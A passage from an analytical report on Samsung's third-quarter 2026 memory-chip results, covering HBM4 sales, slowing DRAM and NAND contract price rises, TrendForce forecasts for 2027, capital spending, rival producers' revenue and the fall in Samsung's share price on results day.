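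| NAND bits shipped | Up by a high single-digit percentage | Up by a low to mid-single-digit percentage |

Samsung told analysts that HBM4 made up 60% of its HBM revenue, according to 이데일리's *2027년 HBM 공급물량, 목표가격 협상 완료돼 솔드아웃* (2026). HBM revenue as a whole grew more slowly than HBM4 revenue. If total HBM revenue in the third quarter is set at 100, HBM4 accounted for 60, up from less than 20 in the second quarter. If sales of older HBM stayed at 40, the total rose from just under 60 to 100, or by about two-thirds. Samsung was probably selling less HBM3E as customers moved to HBM4, in which case the total rose by less.

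Samsung also believed that its HBM market share already matched its DRAM share, which had been its goal. 박 and 박 (2026), in *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판..10개사와 메모리 LTA 협상"(종합)*, infer an HBM share of around 40%, up from 33% in the second quarter. Their estimate relies on Samsung's own statement, so it doesn't independently confirm Samsung's claim.

The weaker shipments fit Samsung's claim that supply is hard to increase. They would also fit a decision to hold chips back, but Samsung's quarterly report gives some evidence against such a decision. *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung's memory lines ran at 100% of capacity from January to September. This figure is the time the machines ran as a share of the time they could have run, so Samsung was not leaving installed machines idle to keep prices high. It does not count any cleanroom space where Samsung could have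 installed more machines but did not.

### Why prices rose more slowly

Samsung's average DRAM price rose about 20% in the third quarter, compared with a mid-40s percentage increase in the second. Its average NAND price rose almost 10%, compared with a high-60s percentage increase. Market-wide contract prices also rose more slowly. The table shows the rise from one quarter to the next.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM contract prices (TrendForce) | Samsung's average DRAM price, including HBM |
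|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% | About 40% |
| January–March 2026 | 93–98% | Just over 90% |
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | Mid-40s |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) | About 20% |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | Not yet reported |

The columns are not directly comparable, because Samsung's average also depends on how much HBM it sells. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports that TrendForce attributed the increase in Samsung's average price to larger HBM4 shipments. Part of the 20% may therefore come from a more expensive mix of products rather than higher prices for the same ones.

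The third-quarter range of 13–18% is a forecast from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), published on 3 July. *삼성전자, 영업익 100조 '新기록'…글로벌 테크기업 새 역사 썼다* (권, 2026) cites it as the actual increase. The real figure may have been a little higher. TrendForce later estimated that DRAM revenue across the industry had grown 24.5%, and Counterpoint put the growth in bits at about 4%, 凤凰网 reported. If Counterpoint was comparing with the previous quarter, the average price including HBM rose by about 20% (1.245 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.20).

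Some media reports gave much larger increases. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) shows the same slowdown, but with contract prices rising about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. A 40% rise across the whole market would have increased revenue by about 46%, nearly twice the actual growth, so these figures probably describe particular products or customers.

Long-term contracts are one cause. Nearly half of the memory that customers buy is subject to a price ceiling, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), which relays TrendForce's research. If prices under those contracts did not rise and the average still rose 12.5%, the middle of TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast, everyone else would pay about 25% more. Real ceilings may allow some increases, but the average understates the increase for buyers without contracts.

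PC and phone makers had also reached the limit of what they could pay. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that phone makers kept cutting production as they used up the last of their cheaper memory. PC makers kept buying, even though expensive parts were hurting laptop sales, because they expected to get less DRAM in 2027. Some were considering GDDR6, an older graphics memory, to reduce costs, but producers were phasing it out.

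TrendForce also attributed the slowdown to already high prices, since the same increase in dollars is a smaller percentage of a higher price. This explains only part of the slowdown, because the increase in dollars also shrank if TrendForce's forecast was right. Memory that cost $100 in the summer of 2025 rose by about $160 to $180 in the spring of 2026, and by about $57 to $86 in the third quarter under that forecast.

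A shortage of server CPUs also held back demand. Cloud companies in the US could not finish servers without them, so their stocks of DRAM grew during the second quarter, according to TrendForce. Some of the memory that Samsung and its rivals sold in their record spring was therefore still in storage. TrendForce expected CPU supplies to improve from the second half of 2026, which would let the cloud companies use these stocks but also build more servers. They ordered more server DRAM in the third quarter, even after they had finished negotiating multiyear contracts.

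The slowdown is therefore ambiguous evidence about the shortage. The gap between supply and demand shrinks when phone makers give up on buying memory, but a price ceiling does not shrink it.

### Prices from October onwards

TrendForce forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). On 1 December, TrendForce still expected a rise of 10–15% for conventional DRAM, and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM.

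In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading producers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. Total output can hardly have been falling that fast, because Samsung's lines were full and TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as producers added capacity and moved to newer processes. The sources more likely meant the memory left over for buyers without long-term contracts.

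TrendForce expected the increases to keep getting smaller in 2027. It presented these forecasts for conventional DRAM in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026):

| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast rise from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| January–March | 5–10% |
| April–June | 3–8% |
| July–September | 0–5% |
| October–December | 0–5% |

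Together these would raise prices by 8% to 31% over the year. If all of TrendForce's forecasts since the spring of 2026 are right, memory that cost $100 in the summer of 2025 will cost about $550 to $650 at the end of 2026 and $590 to $850 at the end of 2027. Counterpoint was slightly more optimistic for buyers and expected prices to stabilize around mid-2027.

### What Samsung said about 2027 and 2028

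Samsung repeated in October that the shortage would get worse in 2027. It expected spending on AI infrastructure to reach a record high and AI demand to exceed supply by more than in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). It also expected its chip division to earn more than in 2026, despite weaker demand from phone and PC makers.

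TrendForce's price forecasts seem to conflict with this, because a gap between supply and demand that widens all year should make prices rise faster, not level off by the summer. The contract ceilings could explain the difference by holding down the average price while buyers without contracts pay more and more. But the forecasts would also fit a milder shortage than Samsung described, in which higher prices drive enough phone and PC makers out of the market to offset the growth in AI demand.

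In October Samsung also repeated that tight supply was likely to continue in 2028, but this time it cited the opinions of various market research firms, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. In July Jaejune Kim had given this as the company's own view, based on customers' requests and the time it takes to build a fab. Samsung may have cited the firms only to sound less self-interested. Their opinions add little independent support, because research firms get much of their information about future supply from the producers.

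The company added that HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, need larger chips and more steps to make their metal wiring, so the same fab produces fewer of them.

Samsung's fourth-quarter guidance could matter more for the forecast than anything it said about 2028. The Chinese transcript gives growth of about 15–20% for DRAM and about 15% for NAND, but doesn't specify whether these figures are for bits or prices. If they are for bits, as Samsung's guidance normally is, its DRAM output would grow in one quarter by more than half of what TrendForce expected the whole industry to add in 2027, and supply would be much less rigid than Samsung had suggested. But the 15–20% range matches TrendForce's forecast for growth in DRAM prices including HBM, so the figures may well be for prices.

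### Capital spending

Samsung spent 29 trillion won on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, up from 16.8 trillion in the second. The chip division accounted for 27.2 trillion. Samsung planned to spend 84.4 trillion won in 2026, 60% more than in 2025, including 76.8 trillion on chips. It had spent 56.9 trillion by the end of September, leaving about 27.5 trillion for the last quarter.

Samsung's spending plans had grown since the spring. In April it expected to spend more than 110 trillion won on research and capital investment combined. By the end of September it had spent 41.8 trillion won on research. Together with its planned capital spending, that would bring the total to more than 126 trillion won, before counting fourth-quarter research.

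Samsung said it was investing in new memory fabs and in its foundry plant in Taylor, Texas, where it had begun moving in equipment. It did not give separate amounts for memory and foundry, or for buildings and machines. The longest-term project is a new chip hub in southwestern South Korea, in which Samsung and SK hynix plan to invest a combined 800 trillion won, according to the Associated Press. The companies announced the hub in June 2026, so it is unlikely to add any memory before 2029.

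### SK hynix and Micron

SK hynix increased its DRAM revenue much faster than its two main rivals in the third quarter. The figures are TrendForce's.

| | DRAM revenue, July–September | Change from April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | +19.4% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | +43.4% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | +10.4% |
| Nanya | $4.2 billion | +59.9% |
| Winbond | $1.5 billion | +48.9% |
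| All producers | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

Micron's long-term agreements may explain part of its slower growth, since the largest cap prices for existing products at spring 2026 levels. Its financial quarter also ends about a month before Samsung's, so the figure may not include some of the latest price increases.

The day before Samsung's results, SK hynix reported a record operating profit. The Korea Times put it at $62.8 billion, or about 84 trillion won at the exchange rate in the Associated Press story. In late September, analysts had expected 78 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), *'삼성 111조·SK하닉 78조' 3Q 최대 실적 전망…"4Q에 기록 또 깬다*.

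SK hynix and Micron remained confident about demand. SK hynix still expected the shortage to last through 2030, and Micron already had buyers for most of its planned 2027 output.

### Why the shares fell on 29 October

Samsung's shares were down about 5% during trading on the day of the results, 이데일리 reported. Samsung had already published the profit figure of 107.4 trillion won on 8 October, so it could not have surprised anyone. The profit was slightly above the 106.6 trillion that analysts expected by then, but below the 111 trillion they had forecast in late September. Revenue was almost 3% lower than expected.

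Samsung planned to return 90 to 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. It had paid or approved 35 trillion so far, including a dividend of 30 trillion that the board approved that day. It said it would spend the remaining 55 to 75 trillion on dividends and on buying back and cancelling shares. The board would decide the final amount and the split between dividends and buybacks in late January 2027, along with a new policy for the following years.

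The higher capital spending probably didn't help investor sentiment. Samsung returns half of its free cash flow to shareholders, so every additional trillion won it spends on fabs leaves them half a trillion less. Investors who feared another glut had a second reason to dislike the spending, because new fabs would add to supply.

The whole market was also weak that day, with the KOSPI falling back to the 5,800s. US government bond yields were at their highest in 24 years, which tends to make shares less attractive. Some analysts doubted that spending on AI would pay off, and South Korea's central bank had warned that the economy was becoming too dependent on chips. It is unclear how much each factor contributed to the 5% fall, but the results alone probably don't explain it.

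### What the autumn could not test

The third quarter was a fair test of Samsung's short-term guidance and of its claim that demand for server memory was still growing. At most, it could also show whether the conditions behind the 2027 forecast still held, not whether that forecast was right.

The additional orders from American cloud companies suggest that they needed the memory, but they may also have ordered it as a precaution. Their DRAM stocks would help show which. If the stocks shrink as more CPUs arrive, the companies needed the memory. If the stocks keep growing, some of the demand that Samsung expects to carry over into 2027 comes from stockpiling.

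The forecast for 2028 was even harder to assess, because it depended on fabs that had not opened and AI budgets that nobody had set. Samsung could still change the outcome by spending enough on machines for existing cleanrooms.
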